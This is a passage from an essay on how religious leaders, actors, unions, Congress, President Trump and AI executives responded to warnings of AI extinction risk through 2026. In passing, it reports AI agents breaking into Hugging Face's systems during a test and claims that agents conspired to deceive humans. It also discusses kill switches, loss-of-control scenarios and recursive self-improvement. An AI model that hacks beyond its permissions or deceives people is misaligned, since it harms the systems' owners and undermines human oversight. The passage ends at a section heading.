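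An American ban would bind the companies that led the field, so it might slow development even if China ignored it. A lasting prohibition would need an agreement between governments with some way to check compliance, and neither the statement nor the declaration mentions one. One of the declaration's smaller signatories, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, takes its name and its model from America's 1946 proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which failed because the Soviet Union would not accept it.

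## 2023 to 2026: religious leaders and artists speak of dignity and meaning

Many religious leaders and artists would say that humanity had lost something essential in a world where machines made every important decision, wrote the novels and played the parts in films, even if AI killed no one and people lived long, comfortable lives. Henry Kissinger had feared for human reason in such a world. Two popes and several actors feared for people's freedom to decide, for their work, and for art made from a person's own experience. Such a loss might count as an existential risk in the broad sense if it were permanent, though few of these speakers said it would be.

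### Pope Francis on choosing and deciding

In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Pope Francis asked governments for a binding treaty on the development and use of AI. On 14 June he became the first pope to address a G7 summit, which Giorgia Meloni hosted in southern Italy. The leaders heard only part of his speech because of time limits, according to *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (USCCB), a report from the American Catholic bishops' conference. The full text is in the Vatican's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024).

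Francis began from the premise that AI is a tool. People used flint knives to cut hides and to kill each other, he said, and they could use fusion to produce clean energy or "to reduce our planet to a pile of ashes". But he thought AI differed from a knife because it can adapt to a task and make choices independently of the person using it. The remark about fusion was the only time in the address that he described the destruction of the world.

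Francis based his main argument on a distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine chooses when it picks one of several possibilities by fixed criteria or statistical inference. A person can also decide, which takes practical wisdom about what is at stake and for whom. Francis said we would condemn humanity to "a future without hope" if we made people depend on the choices of machines, and that human dignity requires proper human control over those choices.

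Francis gave the example of software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The software predicts whether the prisoner will reoffend, using data that may include ethnic origin, education and credit rating, so an unpaid parking fine from years ago can affect the result. He objected that the data may contain prejudices and that a machine cannot take into account that people develop and can surprise us.

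The first objection applies to human judges too. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017) that an algorithm could have cut the number of New York defendants jailed before trial by up to 42% with no increase in crime. If that is right, leaving the decision to judges means jailing many people unnecessarily. Francis's second objection is harder to test because it is about what we owe a prisoner, which better predictions cannot settle. Someone who accepts it could still let a judge consult the software, as long as the judge is free to disagree with it and does so when there is reason to.

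Francis was much more definite about war. He asked the leaders to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately ban them, saying, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." António Guterres had made the same demand to the Security Council the year before, but Francis's reason would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong target.

Francis came closest to expressing a fear of losing control when he said that the good use of advanced AI would not be "fully under the control" of its users or its programmers. He expected that programs would soon communicate directly with each other to improve their performance. But he did not say that people might become unable to stop them, and he then discussed how tools shape the lives of their makers.

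Later in the speech he said that "no innovation is neutral". He argued that technology arranges power by letting some people do things and preventing others from doing them, and that it carries the worldview of its developers. This is hard to reconcile with his opening claim that whether a tool does good or harm depends on how it is used. If a program's design already favours some people, using it well may not be enough. He may have meant that his opening claim is true of knives and only partly true of AI.

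Francis's account of chatbots was less accurate. He said that generative AI searches data and repeats the ideas it finds there, without developing new ones. But a language model does not look up its answers in a store of texts, and six months before the speech, Google DeepMind researchers had used one to find previously unknown constructions in pure mathematics. His concern about students who hand in chatbot answers without thinking about the subject was better founded.

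He praised the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of voluntary principles that Microsoft and IBM had signed in 2020, but said that it was up to politicians to create the conditions for using AI well.

### The Vatican on survival, and Leo XIV's encyclical

The Vatican did address human survival seven months later, in January 2025, when two of its departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI and human intelligence that Francis had approved. *Antiqua et Nova* noted that some AI researchers saw an "existential risk" in autonomous weapons, because a machine that kills with precision is not far from one that destroys on a large scale and could threaten whole regions or even humanity. It said this danger deserved serious attention. The warning concerned weapons the Church already wanted to ban, and it did not depend on a machine pursuing goals of its own.

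Francis died in April 2025. Two days after being elected, his successor told the cardinals that he had chosen the name Leo XIV mainly because of Leo XIII, who wrote *Rerum Novarum* in 1891. That encyclical, a formal papal letter on Catholic teaching, defended factory workers' right to a fair wage and to form unions. The new pope said AI was bringing another industrial revolution, with new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour".

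Leo signed his own encyclical on AI on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and published it ten days later. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo was now providing the moral leadership on AI that JD Vance had hoped for a year earlier.

Leo drew on the biblical story of the Tower of Babel, in which people who share one language try to build a tower that reaches heaven. God confuses their speech, and they abandon the work and scatter across the earth. The story suits a warning about dignity better than one about extinction, because the builders survive but can no longer understand each other.

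Like Francis, Leo rejected the idea that technology is neutral. He had put it more plainly in a November 2025 social media post, writing that "every design choice expresses a vision of humanity". The investor Marc Andreessen answered with a mocking picture, which he later deleted. A companion chatbot illustrates Leo's point. An engineer who designs it to keep a lonely teenager talking for as long as possible has either made a judgement about what the teenager needs or decided not to consider it.

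The encyclical also covers work, war and transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. People who fear for human dignity can disagree sharply with people who fear extinction about transhumanism. Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Many transhumanists would call it a triumph if people one day merged with machines and lived for thousands of years, but the Church, which has long been wary of such plans, might think that humanity had not really survived.

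Some Protestant leaders were more concerned with control of AI. In May 2025 the American evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump, supporting AI tools that cure diseases and opposing smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Moore leads the Congress of Christian Leaders, which later backed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

### Nicolas Cage fears for art and James Cameron for survival

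Press lists of celebrities who fear AI tend to mix very different fears. Nicolas Cage and James Cameron both warned about AI in 2025, for example, but only Cameron was talking about whether humanity would survive.

Nicolas Cage said he was a big believer in "not letting robots dream for us" when he accepted a best actor prize at the Saturn Awards in February 2025 for *Dream Scenario*, a film about a man who appears in strangers' dreams. He warned other actors that if they let AI alter a performance even slightly, the studios would keep asking for more, until financial interests had replaced the truth of the art. He said the job of art was to reflect the human condition through human thought and feeling, and that a robot could not do this. If robots took over that job, he said, we would have "life as robots tell us to know it".

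Cage's argument is partly a prediction that machine-made art will lose its heart and "turn to mush". A 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery casts doubt on this. They showed people, most of them not experts, poems by famous poets and imitations by a chatbot. The readers did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart and rated the chatbot's poems more highly. But they rated a poem lower when told a machine had written it, whether or not that was true. People evidently care who made a work as well as how good it seems, which supports the other part of Cage's argument. An audience that values a performance because a person gave it loses something when a machine gives it, even if nobody can see the difference.

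In August 2025, while planning a film about Hiroshima, Cameron told *Rolling Stone* that there was still a danger of a "Terminator-style apocalypse" if countries joined AI to their weapons, including nuclear ones. He said decisions in such a war might have to be made so quickly that only a superintelligence could process the information. Keeping a human involved might help, he added, but human mistakes had brought the world close to nuclear war before. He named superintelligence as one of three existential threats, along with nuclear weapons and the degradation of nature, and wondered whether it might also be the answer to the other two.

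Cameron was meanwhile trying to use AI in his own films. He had joined the board of Stability AI, which makes image generators, in September 2024, and in April 2025 he said he hoped AI could halve the cost of visual effects without halving the number of people who make them. Later that year he told CBS that he found it "horrifying" that someone could invent an actor and a performance from a text prompt. He therefore shared much of Cage's view of acting, but he accepted AI in visual effects as long as people played the characters.

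### Jobs, faces and copyright

Entertainers have complained about AI mostly through their unions, and mostly about employment. During the 2023 strike, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, called the issues "an existential threat to the profession of acting", according to the Los Angeles Times' *On Labor Day, Hollywood guild leaders tout union solidarity* (2023). In a later SAG-AFTRA statement about the Senate's work on AI, he called the technology both an opportunity and an existential threat "to our livelihood and art". If shortened to "existential threat", either remark would read as a warning about human extinction.

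Actors also object to the use of their faces and voices. In September 2025 a Dutch producer said talent agents were interested in Tilly Norwood, an "actress" her company had made with AI. SAG-AFTRA answered that the character relied on "stolen performances to put actors out of work", as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood* reported. By March 2026 the union was trying to limit such characters in its new contract with the studios, and one proposal was known as the "Tilly tax". Crabtree-Ireland told a workers' summit that month that collective bargaining had been the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Fortune (2026).

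Copyright is a separate dispute, because an AI company can train a model on a writer's scripts without imitating the writer or taking anyone's job. In January 2026, more than 700 actors and other creative workers backed a campaign called "Stealing Isn't Innovation". The Writers Guild got little on AI training in the contract its members ratified in April. Quartz reported that the studios agreed to keep meeting about AI and to notify the guild when they license writers' work for training, but not to pay for it. In October, SAG-AFTRA, the musicians' union and both branches of the Writers Guild asked a federal judge to rule that training on other people's work without permission is not fair use. They accused OpenAI of "appropriating the work of middle- and working-class people", according to *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case* (Phillips).

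Consent and payment would settle much of this, since an actor who agrees to a digital copy and earns a fee each time a studio uses it may have no complaint left. Cage would still object, because he thought an actor who sold that permission was giving up the integrity of the work. No contract between a union and a studio could protect anyone from a superintelligence, which is one reason we can learn little from the unions' success in bargaining about how to deal with extinction risk.

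### The unions answer the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned the public about AI, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, said AI could "kill all humans" within the next decade. The Verge asked Hollywood studios, start-ups and unions for their views. Disney, Netflix, Amazon, Lionsgate and the other studios it contacted did not respond, nor did the film start-ups that use generative AI. SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America East replied, and The Verge reported that entertainment labour groups wanted the public to stay focused on what was already happening. The Labor Heritage Foundation's *What Hollywood Thinks About Existential AI Warnings* excerpts the article.

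The groups' answer is about priorities and leaves open whether Hubinger was right. The Verge pointed out that the tools studios use are different from the systems that had alarmed the researchers and do not seem as dangerous. It makes sense for a union to focus on digital doubles, because an actor who loses a day's work to their own double knows who is responsible and can file a grievance, but can do very little about a model in a laboratory.

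But SAG-AFTRA had sometimes looked beyond its members' immediate interests, supporting California's safety bill in 2024 and the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026. Its leaders evidently thought a union could pursue both these causes and its members' interests. The two also overlap in practice, because OpenAI, the defendant in the copyright case, is one of the companies the researchers were worried about. If courts made it pay for everything it trains on, its models would cost more to build, whatever the reason for the ruling.

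Other people in entertainment also wanted to change the subject. Cheng (2026), in *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, thought people should be talking about regulation. Ben Affleck went further and dismissed predictions that AI would wipe out jobs or humanity as propaganda. Fore (2026), in *Ben Affleck says predictions that AI will wipe out jobs*, quotes him as saying that "more people technically are being employed". Affleck had sold his own AI start-up to Netflix for $587 million earlier that year, so he had profited from the technology he was defending. Film and video jobs in Los Angeles had fallen 30% from their peak in late 2022, but Quartz listed that among the industry's troubles besides AI, so the fall doesn't show that he was wrong about AI's effect on work, and it is irrelevant to extinction.

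### Joseph Gordon-Levitt blames the companies

In October 2026 the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt argued that the AI companies themselves were the threat. He had taken up several different complaints about AI over the previous three years. In July 2023 he wrote in *The Washington Post* that people should receive residuals, the repeat payments actors get for reruns, when AI uses their work. In 2024 he campaigned for California's safety bill. In October 2025 he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. That December he helped found the Creators Coalition on AI, which asked for consent and payment, job protection, limits on deepfakes and a place for humanity in the creative process.

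When he signed the 2025 statement, he gave a comment similar to his 2026 argument, also attacking the companies and their products. The statement itself differs more from his argument, because it would prohibit superintelligence no matter who built it. If the companies are the threat, the remedy might instead be to make them liable for harm, break them up or put them under public ownership.

Those measures could also reduce the danger from superintelligence, since a company under less pressure to make money might take more time over safety. But a government laboratory or a charity that trained a superintelligence by the same methods could also lose control of it. Gordon-Levitt's argument covers why a company might take that risk but not how anyone could take it safely, which is why the statement he signed would stop the charity as well.

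## September to December 2026: Congress and President Trump respond to an insider's warning

The warning that The Verge put to the Hollywood unions began with a post on X by Jacob Coxon on 8 September 2026. Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that he had resigned from Anthropic after four months and given up his equity to raise the alarm. He thought neither company took the dangers seriously and that a pause could be a solution, Axios reported.

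Several people who still worked at Anthropic agreed with him. Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years". Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026).

Coxon's former colleagues were in a good position to confirm his claim about what AI developers believe, but their agreement is not further evidence that the belief is correct. Their timelines also differed, with Coxon's deadline about four years away and Hubinger's ten. Still, Coxon gave something up to make his warning, whereas signing the 2023 extinction statement required nothing of the executives who did so.

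The summer's news had also made it easier to imagine AI acting against its makers' wishes. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. OpenAI said the break-in happened during an internal test that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. The Associated Press counted it among a series of hacks showing that AI agents can conspire to deceive humans (*Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, ABC News, 2026). The break-in gave politicians a recent event to cite, which Hawking and Musk had never had, though it was very far from extinction.

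### The first week in Congress

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, asked Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, to convene a special session on AI. Arizona's other Democratic senator, Ruben Gallego, proposed a bipartisan select committee, a panel that Congress creates to deal with one subject. His office said in a press release that the committee should examine national security, jobs, risks to children and elections, AI's demand for energy, and how America could set up safeguards and still lead the world in AI.

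Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He also invited senators from both parties to a private briefing on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He cited Coxon's post in the invitation. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" when he appeared on the talk show *The View*. Representative Nathaniel Moran, another Texas Republican, wanted prudent rules but wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

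The most senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender, "I think he's wrong," about Coxon. The lawmaker said people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility, but still supported a select committee because it would save the lawmaker's staff from having to learn about AI in depth. Support for the select committee is therefore weak evidence that a politician expected a catastrophe.

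House leaders did little. Johnson told CNN on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". That week the House passed a bill about data centres' electricity costs, then left for a recess until after the election. Luna did not get her special session. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to create a select committee if his party won. However, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cited a Politico report that House Democrats were starting to prepare one with subpoena power.

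### The kill switch bill

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Moran on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Coxon's warning came later and gave Lieu a much better chance to promote the bill.

The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the rules would apply to a system that cost over $100 million in computing to train and had earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

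California's failed 2024 bill would also have required a shutdown capability, but it would have left the decision to use it largely to the developer. Lieu and Moran would give the government a say in that decision too. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that they defined a "loss-of-control scenario" broadly, as one in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. This could include a model that people can still stop easily. The broad definition makes sense because a shutdown order is useful only while somebody can still carry it out.

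However, the Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents that happen outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, and Roll Call reported that OpenAI was using a model it had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Developers will usually run their most capable systems internally before selling them, so the bill would leave out the period when they know a new model least well.

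### Trump's posts of 14 September

Trump said on 10 September that he was not concerned. Over the next few days Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for more government oversight of AI, and on 14 September Trump responded in a series of posts on his site, Truth Social. He wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX", and compared it to the investigation of his links with Russia, his two impeachments and global warming.

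By calling the warnings a hoax, Trump accused people of lying, not just of being mistaken, but he offered no evidence that the researchers disbelieved their own warnings. Instead, he asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as criticism of their business sense. But if regulation would ruin the companies, their leaders had no financial reason to invent the danger, so his question supports the view that they were sincere.

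He also probably went further than he intended when he dismissed "all other things bad", which, taken literally, included even the faked videos that had alarmed him in 2024.

Trump's second argument was about China. He wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. He also wrote that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. If that is right, an American slowdown would let China catch up, which is a serious objection to one country pausing alone.

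That is not a reason to think the danger is imaginary. Eight days later Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He evidently thought the technology could settle a contest between great powers. But a country can win that way only if it can control what it builds, and the researchers had warned that it might not be able to. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi, who was about to make a state visit to Washington, on limits that included a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Either proposal would have answered the objection about China better than an American pause could.

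Trump claimed that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". As evidence, he said his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. It had in fact temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models, so a president can sometimes restrain an AI company without a new law from Congress.

But a president can act only on what he knows, and the public learned of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face only after it had happened. Unless companies have a duty to report such incidents, a president depends on them to do so voluntarily. The guardrail would also expire when Trump's term ends in January 2029, before the end of Coxon's decade and well before the end of Hubinger's. Nobody can promise that the next president will be strong, smart or interested in AI.

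Trump repeated his message that afternoon to a technology conference in Los Angeles, where Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put him on speakerphone during an interview. Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

### Sacks alleges a coordinated campaign

David Sacks blamed the public's fears on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said included former Biden administration officials. In September, Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast *All-In* suggested that the outcry after Coxon's post was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, linked to the coming election and the growing threat from open-source AI (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Free models take customers from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which could gain if frightened governments restricted those models.

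Johnson made a similar argument about timing. "We've all seen this movie before," he said, noting that the election was 49 days away.

Sacks was right that organised groups with rich donors were spreading the warnings, partly by paying video makers. But Basu reported no evidence that anyone had planned Coxon's resignation or his colleagues' replies, and Sacks would have needed such evidence to show that September's outcry was an operation.

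Several facts also fit his theory badly. OpenAI had itself disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which was bad publicity for the company, and a Texas Republican had put his name to a bill in response seven weeks before Coxon's post. Senators made more ambitious proposals in late November than most of them had made in September, although a campaign about the election should have faded once it was over. The warning could still have been true even if campaigners had arranged every post.

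### Republicans who believed it and Republicans who did not

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). "It's not a hoax," said Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was not running for re-election. He thought anyone telling the president otherwise should look at what Anthropic and other companies had seen. Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina, who usually supported Trump, also rejected the word "hoax".

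Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana spoke of "The Terminator risk", in which AI systems would become something like an independent species that did not necessarily share human values and would "no longer work for us". This was a fairly good description of what the researchers feared. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", a claim about public opinion that leaves open whether Trump was right.

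Johnson defended the president by narrowing his claim, saying Trump meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". But Hubinger had put the chance of everyone dying at more than one in ten, rather than predicting it. A person can find that chance intolerable and still be fairly confident of surviving the decade.

Other Republicans thought the AI companies were after money. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Cruz said he had seen "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking", meaning that large companies were seeking rules that would shut out new competitors. This is consistent with what he had said on *The View*, since a senator can want a law on catastrophic risks and still distrust the companies that ask for one. Rick Scott of Florida recalled that when he was governor, businesses that asked for regulation had wanted protection from competition. Ted Budd of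 North Carolina asked whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products". He saw no need to slow down while China did not, but he wanted the companies to focus their engineers on safety.

Cruz and Scott therefore believed that regulation would make the companies richer, while Trump wrote that it would bankrupt them. The effect depends on the rules, since a large company may profit from costly licences but not from a pause in its most important work.

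Scott also said that anyone with a family "shouldn't be building something that's going to kill your family". This is a fair challenge to executives who warn of extinction and keep building AI, but it doesn't answer Coxon, who had stopped building it.

Josh Hawley of Missouri was the most active Republican on the other side. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that swarms of rogue AI agents had removed any doubt about the threat to computer networks, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". They relied more on the hacking incidents, which their colleagues could verify, than on forecasts of extinction. By October, Hawley's campaign was exposing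 a split in the party, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026).

### Sanders and Casar write a prohibition

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, presented their bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* had called only for a prohibition that could one day be lifted.

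The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before building such systems and get approval before releasing them. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

Sanders and Casar had to define what they wanted to ban, which signatories of an open letter don't have to do. They defined superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second part would cover a system that excelled at biology and hacking but was mediocre at everything else. But a regulator who waited for proof that a system could destroy humanity would act too late.

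The bill therefore also bans systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Inspectors could test for these abilities before a system became uncontrollable. But AI agents had already deceived people in the summer's hacks, so the rule might apply to products that millions of people used, depending on how the new department interpreted it. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs.

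Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said an "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill had very little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, but it turned the idea of a prohibition into detailed legal text.

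### Trump accepts voluntary promises

Trump opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI in his UN speech. A week later, on 29 September, he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. The same day he ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, having told the UN that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition.

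The new name makes the debate harder to follow, because the government now uses "superintelligence" even for spam filters. A voter who hears that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence could reasonably conclude that he wants to ban all AI.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave America far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management. He added, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

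These statements are more consistent than they look. In September Trump had said a president was all the control AI needed, and an accord that companies sign with the president, followed by a task force that answers to him, leaves that control with the president. He became more willing to admit that there was something to manage but still did not want Congress to write strict rules.

On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Trump had obtained a promise of outside audits, which the California bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have made compulsory. The task force gave itself until 31 January to produce minimum standards for the companies' internal controls,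 so the companies must choose their auditors a month before the government settles part of what those auditors should check. When Casar presented his bill in September, he had criticised voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk, saying this "is not how this works in any other industry".

### AI in the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

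The exit poll is good evidence that the subject mattered, but it doesn't show how many people were voting about extinction, because its question combined AI with data centres, which many voters disliked because of electricity bills and water use. A farmer worried about his well would have given the same answer as a student who had read Coxon's post. The poll also doesn't show how many people would have voted differently if nobody had mentioned AI.

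Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who as governor had watched Musk silence a room in 2017, wrote to the two candidates for Senate leader on 19 November. In the letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), he named "affordability, accountability, and AI safety" as three priorities for the party. He described young people who could not find a first job, families with rising energy bills and farmers short of water before he turned to experts' warnings of a catastrophic incident. He did not use the word "extinction", probably because he judged that the other worries were more persuasive to politicians who had just won an election.

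Even so, Hickenlooper asked the next leader to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves without people directing the work. He wanted to stop such systems from advancing "beyond our ability to control them". Hawking had warned of the same process in 2014. Gallego also called for a ban on AI that trains itself, along with safety tests before release and an agreement with China and Russia modelled on arms control, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026).

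A ban on a process would be easier to check than a ban on superintelligence, because inspectors could look at how a laboratory works instead of guessing how capable its next model will be. But AI already helps to build the next generation of AI, as Amodei wrote in September, so legislators would have to decide how much a person must contribute before the work stops counting as the machine's own. Neither senator has yet proposed a threshold.

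### What became of the proposals

Congress had passed none of September's main proposals by early December.

| Proposal | Main supporters | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Special session on AI | Luna | The House went into recess instead |
| Power to order a shutdown | Lieu and Moran | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Federal programme to test advanced AI | Hawley and Blumenthal | Not passed |
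| FRONTIER Act, on transparency, audits and incident reports | Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Not passed; Trahan is revising its effect on state laws |
| Ban on superintelligence and pause on advanced AI | Sanders and Casar | Not passed |
| Select committee on AI | Gallego, later joined by others | Still a proposal |

Lieu's bill had gained the most from the election, because House Democrats chose him on 18 November as chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. He wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year. "This is a common sense idea," he told Bloomberg Government.

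Lieu also objected to part of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced. The original text would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including outside audits. States had written most of the binding American rules on advanced AI, so a weak federal law that limited the states could leave companies with fewer obligations than before. Lieu said he would reject any bill that prevented states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, Broadband Breakfast reported, but she had not yet published the new text.

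More senators called for a select committee as the autumn went on. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico did so in late September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and Hickenlooper followed in his November letter. Senate Democrats were still debating how best to move quickly, according to the Associated Press (2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Some House members worried that a new panel would take work from existing committees. Hickok and Rotenberg were more concerned about secrecy. They wrote that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, had wasted an opportunity in 2023 by doing much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors, and they wanted the next leader to work in public. Sanders had also chosen a private briefing in September.

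By 4 December, Democrats were preparing AI legislation for the new Congress, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Any bill unfinished when the old Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control the timetable, which Johnson used in September to avoid a vote. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes. They will also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

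## September to December 2026: business leaders and King Charles on slowing AI down

Jacob Coxon's warning also divided the people who run AI companies. Within a week of his post, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips used to train and run most of these models, thought the risks were overblown.

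In 2023 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed the 22-word extinction statement but not the pause letter. In late 2026 they asked for something that could cost them money.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei opposes a general pause, though some people heard the executives' appeals as a call for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he outlined a law under which work would continue more slowly. Leading laboratories would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block a risky training run. A laboratory with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

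Laboratories already use AI to develop AI, so a stronger model may shorten the time until its successor arrives and leave people less time to check each one. A fixed wait would guarantee evaluators some time. It is a much smaller demand than the six-month pause in the 2023 letter, because the company could keep selling the model during the wait.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how such a law is written, since costly requirements might protect it from smaller competitors. David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture" for this kind of reason. But the company with the strongest model would have to wait first, and that company is often Anthropic, so this part of the plan is hard to explain as a way to make money.

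The executives could have slowed down without a law, and their critics were entitled to ask why they didn't. A company that held back alone might have lost customers, and an agreement by all of them to hold back products might have broken American antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors to limit what they sell. These are reasonable grounds for asking the government to act, but they don't excuse a company from taking precautions it can afford on its own.

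Altman's support was the bigger surprise, because he had criticised the pause letter in 2023 and OpenAI had opposed California's safety bill in 2024. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. That may have changed his mind, or it may have persuaded him that rules were coming anyway and that he would do better to help shape them.

### Musk's odds and Musk's company

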